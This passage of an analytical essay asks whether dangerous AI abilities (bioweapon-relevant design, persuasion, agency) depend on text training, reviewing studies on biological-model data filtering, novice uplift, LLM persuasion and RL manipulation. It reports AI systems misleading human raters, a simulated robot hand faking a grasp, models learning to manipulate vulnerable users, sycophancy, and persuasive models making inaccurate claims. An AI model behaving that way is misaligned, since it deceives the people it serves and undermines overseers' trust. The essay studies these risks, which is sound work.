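Filtering hardly affected the models' predictions for non-viral proteins, changing the error by no more than 0.008 nats at any model size. A nat is a unit based on the natural logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the right answer, so this is a difference of less than 1% in that probability. On viral proteins, the widest filter raised the error of the 650-million-parameter model by 0.161 nats, so the filtered model gave the right amino acid a probability about 15% lower on average (e^(−0.161) ≈ 0.85). The narrowest filter removed only about one sequence in 900 but raised the error by 0.102 nats, nearly two-thirds as much.

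As in Rathi and Radford's language models, the loss from filtering grew with every increase in model size, because the unfiltered models improved faster than the filtered ones. The result was similar when the models were tested on identifying which distant parts of a protein touch each other when it folds. The filter that removed all viral proteins lowered the 150-million-parameter model's score on viral proteins by 1.6 percentage points and the largest model's by 2.8, while the largest model's score on non-viral proteins rose slightly.

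A third test asked the models to predict the effects of mutations. Biologists had already measured how well many mutated versions of a protein work, and the researchers compared each model's ranking of the mutations with the measured ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows how much the correlation improved from the smallest model to the largest when the filter removed all viral proteins.

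| Proteins tested | Improvement without filtering | Improvement with filtering | Share kept (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 | 36% (13–60%) |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 | 99% (96–103%) |

The share kept is the filtered models' improvement divided by the unfiltered models' improvement. For viral proteins, it is 0.071 / 0.196, or about 0.36. On this central estimate, about a third of what a larger model gained on viral proteins came from studying other proteins, and the rest depended on viral data. The interval excludes both a share near 1, which would mean that learning about proteins in general was enough, and a share of 0, which would mean that it was useless for viruses.

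How much carries over seems to depend on the property being predicted. Filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's fitness (how well it functions) more than predictions of its stability. A likely reason is that all proteins fold under the same physical laws, so a model can learn about stability from any of them, but a viral protein's function may have no close equivalent elsewhere.

The average loss also varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, supplied only six of the 31 sets of viral measurements but accounted for just over half of the average loss in the largest model. They were the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that filtering reduced the ability. The unfiltered models predicted the sequences of other families less well, so filtering had less ability to remove there. The team trained each model only once, so chance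 differences between training runs may have affected the results. They also stopped training earlier than ESM-2's original developers had, while the damage from filtering was still growing, so longer training might have produced a larger effect.

### What fine-tuning restored

When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins, the models regained nearly all the lost performance. The 3-billion-parameter model cost the most to fine-tune, at less than 80 dollars of computing. By the usual rule of thumb for estimating training computation, its fine-tuning used under half a percent of the computation that went into its original training. The cost rose with size because the larger models had more to recover. It doesn't include finding the sequences, most of which are public. Fine-tuning also made the models slightly worse on non-viral proteins.

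The filter is therefore a weak safeguard against anyone who has both the model and the data, and Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to one or the other. As evidence about cause, the recovery after so little training fits the 36% figure well. The filtered models had already learned a great deal about proteins, so they needed only a little further training on viral data, but this general learning did not replace that data. In a further experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins alone. It recovered some of its lost skill at predicting viral mutations but remained behind an unfiltered model with the same extra training.

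These results can't settle what would happen with a general AI, because the protein models are general only in that they can apply what they learn from one protein family to another. They can't read a paper, reason from chemistry, search a database or plan an experiment, and a general system could use any of these to obtain what its training data lacked. Maiwald and colleagues suspect that filtering would work less well even for protein models that look up related sequences before making a prediction. The 36% figure also comes from a single model design, with at most 3 billion parameters, that does relatively poorly on viral proteins even without a filter. A much larger or better model might transfer more of its general learning, or less.

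The study is much stronger evidence against the narrower idea that an ability must appear once a model is large enough and has learned enough about related subjects. When only some virus families were removed from the training data, performance fell mainly on those families, and training on other viruses did not make up for the loss.

### Whether AI has to be general to be dangerous

MegaSyn and Evo 2 suggest that concern about weapons should not wait for human-level AI. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an expert with bad intentions needs only a model with strong biological abilities. AI has progressed unevenly, far beyond human ability at some tasks and well below it at others. If this continues, the article predicts that the first society-wide harm will come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

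The biological example is the article's strongest. The article also cites the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o as a sign of how harmful today's systems can be. But GPT-4o learned from text and converses on almost any subject, so its flattery isn't evidence of what a narrow system would do.

A 2023 American executive order did single out biological models. It required developers to report any model trained mainly on biological sequences with more than 10²³ operations (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*). The European Commission later chose the same figure for general-purpose models. Since the order was issued, developers have built genome models above the American threshold, and a new administration revoked the order in January 2025.

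In May 2025, Pannu and colleagues knew of no published biosecurity assessment by an outside party of a model trained on biological sequences or structures. They listed examples of dangerous abilities that such models might acquire, and judged that only one, designing viral variants that evade immunity, had been fully achieved and scientifically validated. RAND, an American research organisation, has since worked with the Centre for Long-Term Resilience on a Global Risk Index of biological AI tools, which RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* builds on. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe presented the index in January 2026 in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* and described these tools as "a different threat surface" from language models. Another RAND report, published in August 2026 and covered in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026),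 recommends nine measures, including protecting biological tools and datasets.

A risk index rates what a tool might contribute and does not measure harm. Maiwald and colleagues point out that no benchmark yet translates a biological model's test scores into a level of danger. But the assessments and the experiments both support the conclusion that biological data can be a source of risk, even when a model has not been trained on text.

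The argument that narrow models are dangerous still assumes an expert user. MegaSyn produces a list of chemical structures, but its user has to know what to ask for, recognise which proposals are mistaken, and have the skills and facilities to do the rest. A general model can explain the background, help plan the work and suggest why a step failed. It may also operate the narrow tool for the user. Pannu and colleagues saw early signs that language models could help people use biological models for complex tasks, and expected this to open the tools to less experienced researchers. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body, focuses on combining agents that can plan with tools that can design.

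Each side of the argument therefore applies to a different part of the risk. Training on biological data can give a model the ability to design something harmful, and a general model might let more people use that ability. The general model has to communicate with its user, so it must have learned language somehow, and today's models learned it from text.

### How much language models help novices

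Researchers can measure how much a general model helps a beginner. An early RAND study found that the language models then available did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. But most published studies of this kind looked at searching for information and planning on paper, where a chatbot might be expected to do best.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested the question in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other could use the internet and the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers turned off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on five tasks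 that together simulated producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). One more success in the first group would have made the rates almost equal, so the main result shows no sign of an effect in either direction.

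People who used language models did modestly better on other measures. They had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059). They also reached that point about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could range from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling. People with language models also got further through the work before giving up or running out of time, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked.

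The participants' experience helps to explain the small effect. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single language model. Much laboratory skill is manual and visual, and video can demonstrate it better than text. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for routine procedures, but in a task that involved analysing genetic sequences they often made mistakes that a beginner was unlikely to notice. Over the eight weeks, people who had the models came to think them less helpful, while people who didn't have them became more convinced that they would have helped.

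The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them, but far fewer people succeeded. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The work was also easier than a real attempt would be, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate for newer models or for systems connected to specialised tools. The trial did not test general agents paired with biological design tools.

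The trial is also limited as evidence about text training. Both groups could search human writing online, including textbooks, papers and forums, and one group could also question a model trained on such writing. The trial therefore measures what the model adds to the text. It had no group helped by a general AI that had learned some other way.

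## Where persuasive skill comes from

A system that can explain a laboratory procedure to a beginner can also try to change the beginner's mind. Persuading people in conversation takes fluent language, facts to cite and enough understanding of people to predict how the listener will react. A persuader gets better with feedback on which attempts worked. The system also needs a reason to persuade, such as an instruction or a reward.

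A language model gets its language, most of its facts and its understanding of people from text. Text contains less feedback on what persuades people, because a speech rarely comes with a measurement of how many minds it changed. Learning to predict text also doesn't give a model a reason to persuade anyone. Developers can add feedback in post-training, and a user can supply a reason in a one-line prompt.

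If persuasive skill were simply a by-product of general ability, more capable models would persuade better and other training choices would make little difference. Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at the University of Oxford, has led three large studies that help test this.

### Model size and written messages

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write short messages arguing for one side of each of ten American policy issues. They then asked 25,982 American adults how much they agreed with a policy. Some had just read a model's message, some had read one by a human researcher, and the rest had read nothing. The researchers fine-tuned all the open-weight models in the same way, so that differences between them would mostly reflect their size.

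A model of average size moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points. The effect grew with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so making a model k times larger added

1.26 × ln(k) percentage points

Doubling a model's size therefore added about 0.9 points, whether it started with one billion parameters or a hundred billion. Qwen1.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, persuaded people about as well as Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, two of the best models of the time. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human researchers.

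Hackenburg and his co-authors then looked for what made the larger models more persuasive. They measured the messages' length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and use of moral and emotional language, but the only reliable predictor of persuasion was whether a message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Once they adjusted for this, model size no longer had a statistically significant effect. The leading models already had perfect scores on this measure, so they expected larger models to be only slightly more persuasive.

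The researchers had not planned this analysis or trained any of the models to persuade. But the result suggests that, for a single message, extra size mainly helped weak models write coherently. Text training supplies that ability, and a system that had never learned a language would lack it.

### What makes a conversation persuasive

Conversation gives a persuader the chance to answer the listener's objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models about one or more of 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade them of a chosen position, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Talking with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversations' effect remained.

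The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions, and measured how much each change added.

| Change | Added persuasion (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the pretraining compute | 1.59 |
| A hundred times the pretraining compute | 3.19 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
| A scoring model picks each reply (open models) | 2.32 |
| A scoring model picks each reply (commercial models) | 0.63 |
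| Fine-tuning on successful conversations (open models) | 0.26, not statistically significant |
| An instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the listener | 0.43 |

In the version later published in Science, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the starting effect of the leading models at 10.6 points. They conclude that near-future gains in persuasiveness will probably come more from post-training and prompting than from scale.

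That conclusion is about the next increase in model size, but scale had already contributed a great deal. The open models that received identical post-training ranged from Qwen1.5-0.5B to Llama 3 405B, which took about 5,000 times as much computation to pretrain. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computation added 1.83 points, so the whole range accounts for nearly 7 points, more than any other change in the table. Scale is also an imperfect proxy for general ability, because models pretrained with more computation have usually been trained on more text.

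The two versions of GPT-4o are the most striking comparison, since they were thought to be the same size. But OpenAI has not disclosed everything it changed between them, and the newer version may have been better at many other things too. Even if post-training made it more persuasive, that training may not have been aimed at persuasion.

The scoring model gives cleaner evidence. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the listener's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model generated at least 12 possible replies and the scoring model picked one. The persuading model's parameters stayed the same, so it gained no general ability. Yet the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a good laptop, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching or beating the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

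In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems." This understates how much the small model depended on a larger one. Fine-tuning it to copy successful conversations added almost nothing, and the scoring model that did help was a fine-tuned copy of GPT-4o, so the complete system included a large general model. But GPT-4o on its own, without the scores' measured feedback on which replies work, was no more persuasive than this combination.

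A model's persuasiveness depends on its training data as well as its general ability. If developers collect the right data, they can make a model 50% more persuasive without improving it at anything else. General ability still matters, and seems to matter most among the weakest models, which struggle to hold a sensible conversation.

### Facts, accuracy and knowledge of the listener

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling the model to rely on facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.34 when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Methods that depend more on psychological insight, such as moral reframing (presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences), did worse than the simple instruction to be persuasive.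 Across strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

Many of the claims were inaccurate. When told to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made over 25 claims per conversation, but only 62% were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Using the scoring model to pick replies also reduced the open models' accuracy by 2.22 percentage points. The researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt, with nearly 30% of claims inaccurate.

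Falsehood itself doesn't seem to make a model more persuasive. When told to invent information, Llama 3.1 405B made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A more likely explanation is that a model asked for many facts runs out of good ones and makes up plausible ones. Either way, the model draws on what it learned from text, since it has to know the subject or at least what a fact about it sounds like.

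Knowing about the individual listener made surprisingly little difference. The researchers gave some models the person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and trained others using details such as age and party. No method added a full point. This counts against the fear that AI will persuade mainly by tailoring arguments to each person. It is weaker evidence about whether a general understanding of people matters, because every model in the study already had a broad idea of how people argue and what they find convincing, and the researchers could not remove it.

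### Language models against expert persuaders

These studies mostly compared models with one another. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared models with people who had good reason to try hard. In four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

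The models moved opinion by about 13 percentage points, and the debaters by 8.3. The best performers from a persuasion tournament among ordinary people moved it by 7.2 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and randomly chosen members of the public by 4.7. No individual human was reliably better than the models' average.

The researchers then tried to close the gap by coaching 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The coaching tool let them practise against the AI, see how well their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. The debaters then used 54% more checkable claims but did not become significantly more persuasive, and the models still led by 4.1 points.

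Slowing the models down worked much better. A debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while a model produced 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the models' lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Listeners also rated the slowed models' arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. Their sense of being understood fell only about half as much as those two ratings.

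The slowed models had the same general ability and the same understanding of people as the unrestricted models. Whatever insight into people they had was enough to draw with some of the world's best debaters, but it doesn't explain why the unrestricted models won. They won because they could recall and write out far more material in the time available. However, the restriction changed length and speed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The researchers had also told the models to rely on information, and a model told to rely on sympathy might lose less from being slowed down.

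In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Each person they tried to persuade received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. Donating part of a small bonus is very different from changing a vote, and canvassers who usually meet people in person may do worse when they have to type.

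The models changed opinions more than the human experts did, but most of the effect faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the listeners again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the models' effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the experts' from 7.3 to 0.4. The researchers found no remaining effect on donations after four and a half months.

### Influence without language

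All these models learned from text, so they can't show whether a system could learn to influence people without it, but several narrower systems can. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained an artificial opponent to steer people's choices in simple games.

The researchers first trained a very small neural network, with no more than ten internal units, to predict a player's next move from records of earlier players. This network served as a simulated person. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, rewarding it whenever the simulated person did what they wanted. The adversary trained against the simulation hundreds of thousands of times before the researchers tried it on real people.

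In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice was rewarded. The adversary decided which squares carried a reward on each round and tried to make players prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply give the target more. Even so, 157 real players chose the target 70% of the time.

In simulations, the adversary rewarded the player for choosing the target square until the player settled on it. It then assigned the other square's rewards to rounds in which the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player never saw most of those rewards. If the player began to stray from the target, the adversary briefly rewarded that choice more often.

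This depended on knowing about people in particular. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against a standard learning algorithm instead of the simulated person, which was modelled on a few hundred people's button presses. Against the simulated person, the new adversary achieved only 58.1%, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained on human records.

A third network of the same kind learned to exploit trust. Players received 20 units of money in each of ten rounds and could send some of it to a partner, played by the network. The experimenters tripled whatever the players sent, and the partner decided how much to return. When trained to earn as much as possible, the network repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. This resembles a confidence trick, but the network learned it from reward alone, without any description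 of how swindlers work. When the researchers changed the reward to favour equal earnings, the network learned to split the money more fairly.

Later research has repeated the basic result with other methods. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, ran a competition in which teams designed reward schedules to bias people's choices between two options. Some teams used mathematical models of how people learn, and others used principles from psychology. The mathematical models worked best, according to Loewenstein's abstract *Towards Choice Engineering*. But *Behind RaCaS*, written by the team behind one entry, reports that the team's fairly simple rule, which offered people a predictable pattern, led them to choose the target 69.8% of the time and beat every other entry. The two accounts may cover different parts of the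 competition. Dezfouli's adversary achieved almost exactly the same rate, so in a game this simple, a rule written by people who understand the players can do about as well as deep reinforcement learning.

Robots have learned to influence people through physical actions. In *RILI* (2022), a robot pushed blocks across a table to a person building a tower. After training in simulation, it learned within 35 interactions to pass the blocks in a way that led people to build the tower it was rewarded for. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes agents that learned from recordings of people working together. Such an agent might learn, for example, that putting a plate beside someone makes them more likely to serve the food.

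Recommender systems, the programs that choose what to show people on music and video services, have a similar opportunity on a much larger scale. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) gives the example of a music service that rewards its program for the total number of listens. If fans of one band listen more than anyone else, the program can increase its reward by turning other listeners into fans of that band. It only has to discover which recommendations lead to more listening, and needn't represent them as changing anyone's taste. The example shows how the incentive works, but doesn't establish that any real service has changed its users' preferences this way.

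A system can influence people even without a model of their behaviour. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* describes how researchers used image-recognition networks to calculate small changes to pictures. For example, when people had to say which of two nearly identical pictures looked more like a cat, the changes biased their choice in the same direction as the networks' answers. This works because the networks and human vision respond to some of the same details.

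The experiments show that a system can learn what influences people without reading anything they have written, but none of these systems changed what anyone believed about an important matter. The players in Dezfouli's games earned a cent for each smiling face, had only a few moves available and had no reason to be wary. Most of the systems also still needed some record of human behaviour. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* explains why. The opportunities for influence come from the ways real people fall short of perfect reasoning, so an agent that assumed its partners were perfectly rational would never find them.

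### Training for approval

Misleading behaviour can also appear when nobody has asked a system to influence people. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots using human judgements instead of a programmed score. People watched pairs of video clips and picked the better one. A network learned to predict their choices, and the robots learned by trial and error to do whatever the network rated highly.

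In OpenAI's account of the work, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to the people watching to have grasped it. The hand had no language and no knowledge that anyone was watching. Some of its random movements looked like success, people approved of them, and training made those movements more common. The researchers fixed this by adding lines to the scene that made distance easier to judge.

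Developers now use essentially the same method on language models, with raters comparing answers instead of video clips. Raters can reward only what they notice, so if they sometimes approve a wrong answer because it sounds confident, the training makes confident wrong answers more likely. If they prefer answers that agree with them or praise their work, the training also makes agreement and praise more likely, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

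In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether models' answers were correct, before and after the models were trained on human approval. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate, although nobody had asked the models to deceive. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems.

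Training on users' approval can have worse effects than training on paid raters' approval, because some users like things that harm them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of those users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. Because the users were simulated, the experiment is better evidence of what the reward encourages than of how often real people would be manipulated. A milder case occurred in public in 2025, when GPT-4o became extremely flattering. OpenAI traced this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

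The robot hand and the chatbot both went wrong because their rewards depended on how things looked to a person. Text training can't be the cause, because the hand had none, but it does add many more ways to please. The hand could only find a misleading position, while a language model can already flatter, reassure, change the subject and sound like an expert. It can also tell from a few sentences which of these a person is likely to respond to. Training on human approval then selects from behaviour that the model has largely learned from text.

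### The argument that strong persuasion requires general reasoning

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think it is not possible to build an AI that is a brilliant persuader and nothing else, even if narrow systems can influence people. Their website discusses a suggestion they heard from senior people in AI. The suggestion was that a company could use a persuasive AI to talk the world's politicians into banning dangerous AI, and could build it safely because it would only talk.

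*What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that an AI able to convince anyone of anything would also be able to do other things. People would be wary of an AI known for this ability, and if one leader came out of a meeting with it holding completely different opinions, few others would volunteer to go next. To succeed anyway, the AI would have to imagine many possible reactions and find a path through them to an unlikely result, so it would need to be able to think at least the thoughts that people think. Machinery that can do this can also work on other problems, and developers who grow an AI by training can't confine it to predicting people. The piece compares this to an AI that has learned to drive red cars, which nobody should be surprised to see driving a blue one.

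Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted roughly the opposite around 2023, writing that AI would be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it reached general intelligence (Krywko, 2025, *Researchers find what makes AI chatbots politically persuasive*).

The two sides mean different things by "superhuman". Language models are already superhuman if the word means outperforming skilled people in text conversations. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of the listeners who began as opponents ended up as supporters. The models achieved this mainly by supplying more information faster, which doesn't require a deeper understanding of people than a good debater has. An AI that could change the mind of a wary head of government would have to be far more persuasive. Paid volunteers discussing public policy with a stranger have little to lose by changing their minds, and most of the change disappeared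 within months.

Dezfouli's adversary is a more awkward case for the argument, because it does almost exactly what the website describes. It predicts how a person will react and plans a series of moves towards an unlikely result. Its model of the person has ten units or fewer and could never be used for anything else. Such a small model is enough only because the player has just two squares to choose from. A politician can ask about the budget, doubt the evidence, consult a rival or leave the room, and an AI that can deal with all of these needs to know about budgets, evidence and rivals. Persuasion therefore requires more generality when the other person can respond in more ways, and *If Anyone Builds It* is probably right that an open conversation requires a lot.

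Language models also fit this pattern, since they are both the best persuaders anyone has measured and the most general systems in existence. No narrow program has come close to them in open conversation, but the comparison is hardly fair because narrow programs can't hold one.

Even if the argument is right and a very persuasive AI must be general, that doesn't support the rejoinder that any general AI would be persuasive. A brilliant engineer may be a poor salesman, and an AI that had worked only on physics and mathematics might know even less about people than the engineer does. Some researchers have proposed building AI without models of humans for this reason. Such a system could have plenty of general ability and still lack the language, knowledge of people and feedback that make today's models persuasive.

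## How a prediction model becomes an agent

Agency, the ability to act towards goals, doesn't depend on language. An AI that knew nothing about people could still run a power station or steer a drone. A developer can build an agent from three parts: a model that predicts the outcome of each action, a score for each outcome, and a search for the action with the best expected score.

### Prediction, score and search

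In symbols, the agent chooses the action

a* = argmaxₐ Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the predicted probability of outcome o after action a, and U(o) is the score for that outcome. The sum is the expected score of an action, and argmax picks the action with the highest sum.

Suppose a delivery program has to choose between the motorway and the back roads. It predicts a 60% chance that the motorway is clear and the van arrives early, and a 40% chance that a jam makes the van late. On the back roads, the van has a 5% chance of arriving early, a 90% chance of arriving on time and a 5% chance of arriving late. The firm scores an early delivery as 10, an on-time delivery as 8 and a late delivery as 0.

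Motorway: 0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 0 = 6.0

Back roads: 0.05 × 10 + 0.90 × 8 + 0.05 × 0 = 7.7

The program chooses the back roads. If the firm decides that only early deliveries count and scores an on-time delivery as 0, the totals become 6.0 and 0.5, and the program chooses the motorway. Its predictions haven't changed, but changing one number has given it a different goal.

A program that works out the best action is an agent only if it also carries out that action. A tool can do the same calculation, but it displays the result for a person to consider. Holden Karnofsky, a charity researcher who later worked on AI risk, explained this distinction using Google Maps, in a passage that the independent writer Gwern Branwen quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*.

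This recipe does not require text. The predictions could come from a weather model or a factory simulation, as long as they cover the results of the available actions.

### Looking more than one step ahead

Most goals take several actions, and the best opening move may achieve nothing by itself. Suppose the delivery program can first check a traffic report, which costs 1 point in lost time but reveals whether the motorway is clear. It would then take the motorway 60% of the time, for 10 points, and the back roads 40% of the time, for an expected 7.7:

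0.60 × 10 + 0.40 × 7.7 − 1 = 8.08

This beats the 7.7 points for setting off at once. The program gathers information because information helps it deliver parcels, even though nobody gave it the goal of gathering information. This is a harmless case of the instrumental convergence that Omohundro and Bostrom warned about.

AIXI, a theoretical agent, extends the same calculation to any number of steps and to environments the agent knows nothing about at first. Hutter (2003) developed it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* by combining the theory of rational choice with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which covers cases where the true probabilities are unknown.

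At each step, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward. It then considers every computer program that could have produced everything it has observed so far. It weights the programs by length, halving the weight for each extra bit. AIXI uses each program to predict what would follow from every possible series of actions, averages the predictions by weight and adds up the future rewards. It takes the first action of the best plan, on the assumption that it will choose equally well at every later step. After the next observation, it discards the programs that predicted something else and repeats the calculation.

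*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) describes AIXI as a generalisation of the best possible passive predictor to agents that act. AIXI is therefore a mathematical version of the step from prediction to agency, and text has no special role in it. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) says that AIXI could learn any learnable task, but that it is more a formal definition than an algorithm. No computer can run AIXI exactly, because that would require running through every possible program. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) reports that algorithms which approximate AIXI are still impractical.

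A real developer has to get a good predictor some other way, which is usually the difficult part. AIXI shows that a general agent doesn't need text in principle, but it doesn't show how many resources it would take to build one without text.

### Why a general agent must contain a predictor

The recipe turns a predictor into an agent. Conversely, *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can set goals for a sufficiently capable agent and watch its choices can recover a predictive model of its surroundings, however the agent was built or trained.

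The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, fixed probabilities of moving between them, and a way for the agent to reach any state from any other. The agent sees the full current state and doesn't choose its actions at random. Each goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one room and then another, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

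Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. For n greater than 1, the estimate recovered from the agent's choices differs from P by no more than

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for an agent that can handle 50 subgoals and about 0.03 for one that can handle 500. An agent that succeeds at longer tasks must therefore contain a more accurate model.

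The proof works by offering the agent a choice of bets. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. We let the robot choose between two tasks. It can turn left and push the door 100 times, succeeding if the door opens 30 times or fewer, or it can turn right and do the same, succeeding if the door opens more than 30 times. A competent robot will generally choose the task that is more likely to succeed. If we repeat the offer with different thresholds, we can estimate how often the door opens from the threshold at which the robot changes its choice.

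Richens and colleagues also tested agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the assumptions of the proof. The researchers still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, and the error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can act perfectly without containing any information about these probabilities. They also caution that although the theorem shows that a model exists in the agent's behaviour, it doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the theorem to agents that choose partly at random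 or can't see everything around them, and reduced the number of goals an agent must be able to achieve for the theorem to apply.

The theorem gives limited support to the rejoinder in the dispute about text. An agent whose long-term goals depended on how people react would need some model of their reactions, even if it had never read any text. But "general" here means able to achieve many goals within one environment. An agent that had only operated in a video game would contain a model of the game but would have no reason to know any virology. Even within the game, it might know little about very rare events.

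### From text predictor to tool user

After pretraining, a language model can predict text, but it has no goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with a model that has learned only the distribution of human text and has no such preference. But the text model can still write as someone with a goal would. If the prompt states a goal and describes the situation, a likely continuation is what a person pursuing that goal would write next.

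A fairly simple program can turn this into action:

1. A user writes a goal, such as finding out why a website is slow.
2. The program adds a list of the commands that the model may use.
3. The model writes a command.
4. The program runs it and adds the result, or any error message, to the prompt.
5. The model writes another command, and the cycle continues until the model reports that it has finished or the program reaches a limit.

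*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes two early versions of this loop. ReAct prompts the model to write out its reasoning along with its actions, and AutoGPT also has it break the goal into subgoals.

In this loop, the model draws on solutions that people have already found, without using an explicit score or comparing every available action. For example, someone has written about slow websites and recommended checking the database first, so the model can begin with a sensible plan without working it out by trial and error.

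Text training also gives the model a way to act, because software accepts commands and code, and the web contains a great deal of both. A short program can carry out hundreds of small actions in the right order, which is why Wang and colleagues had their model write code instead of choosing one movement at a time.

Text also makes goals easy to specify. Someone training an agent by reinforcement learning has to turn the goal into a reward that a computer can calculate, which can be hard for a goal like "make this report clearer". With a language model, the user can state the goal in words.

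### What reinforcement learning adds

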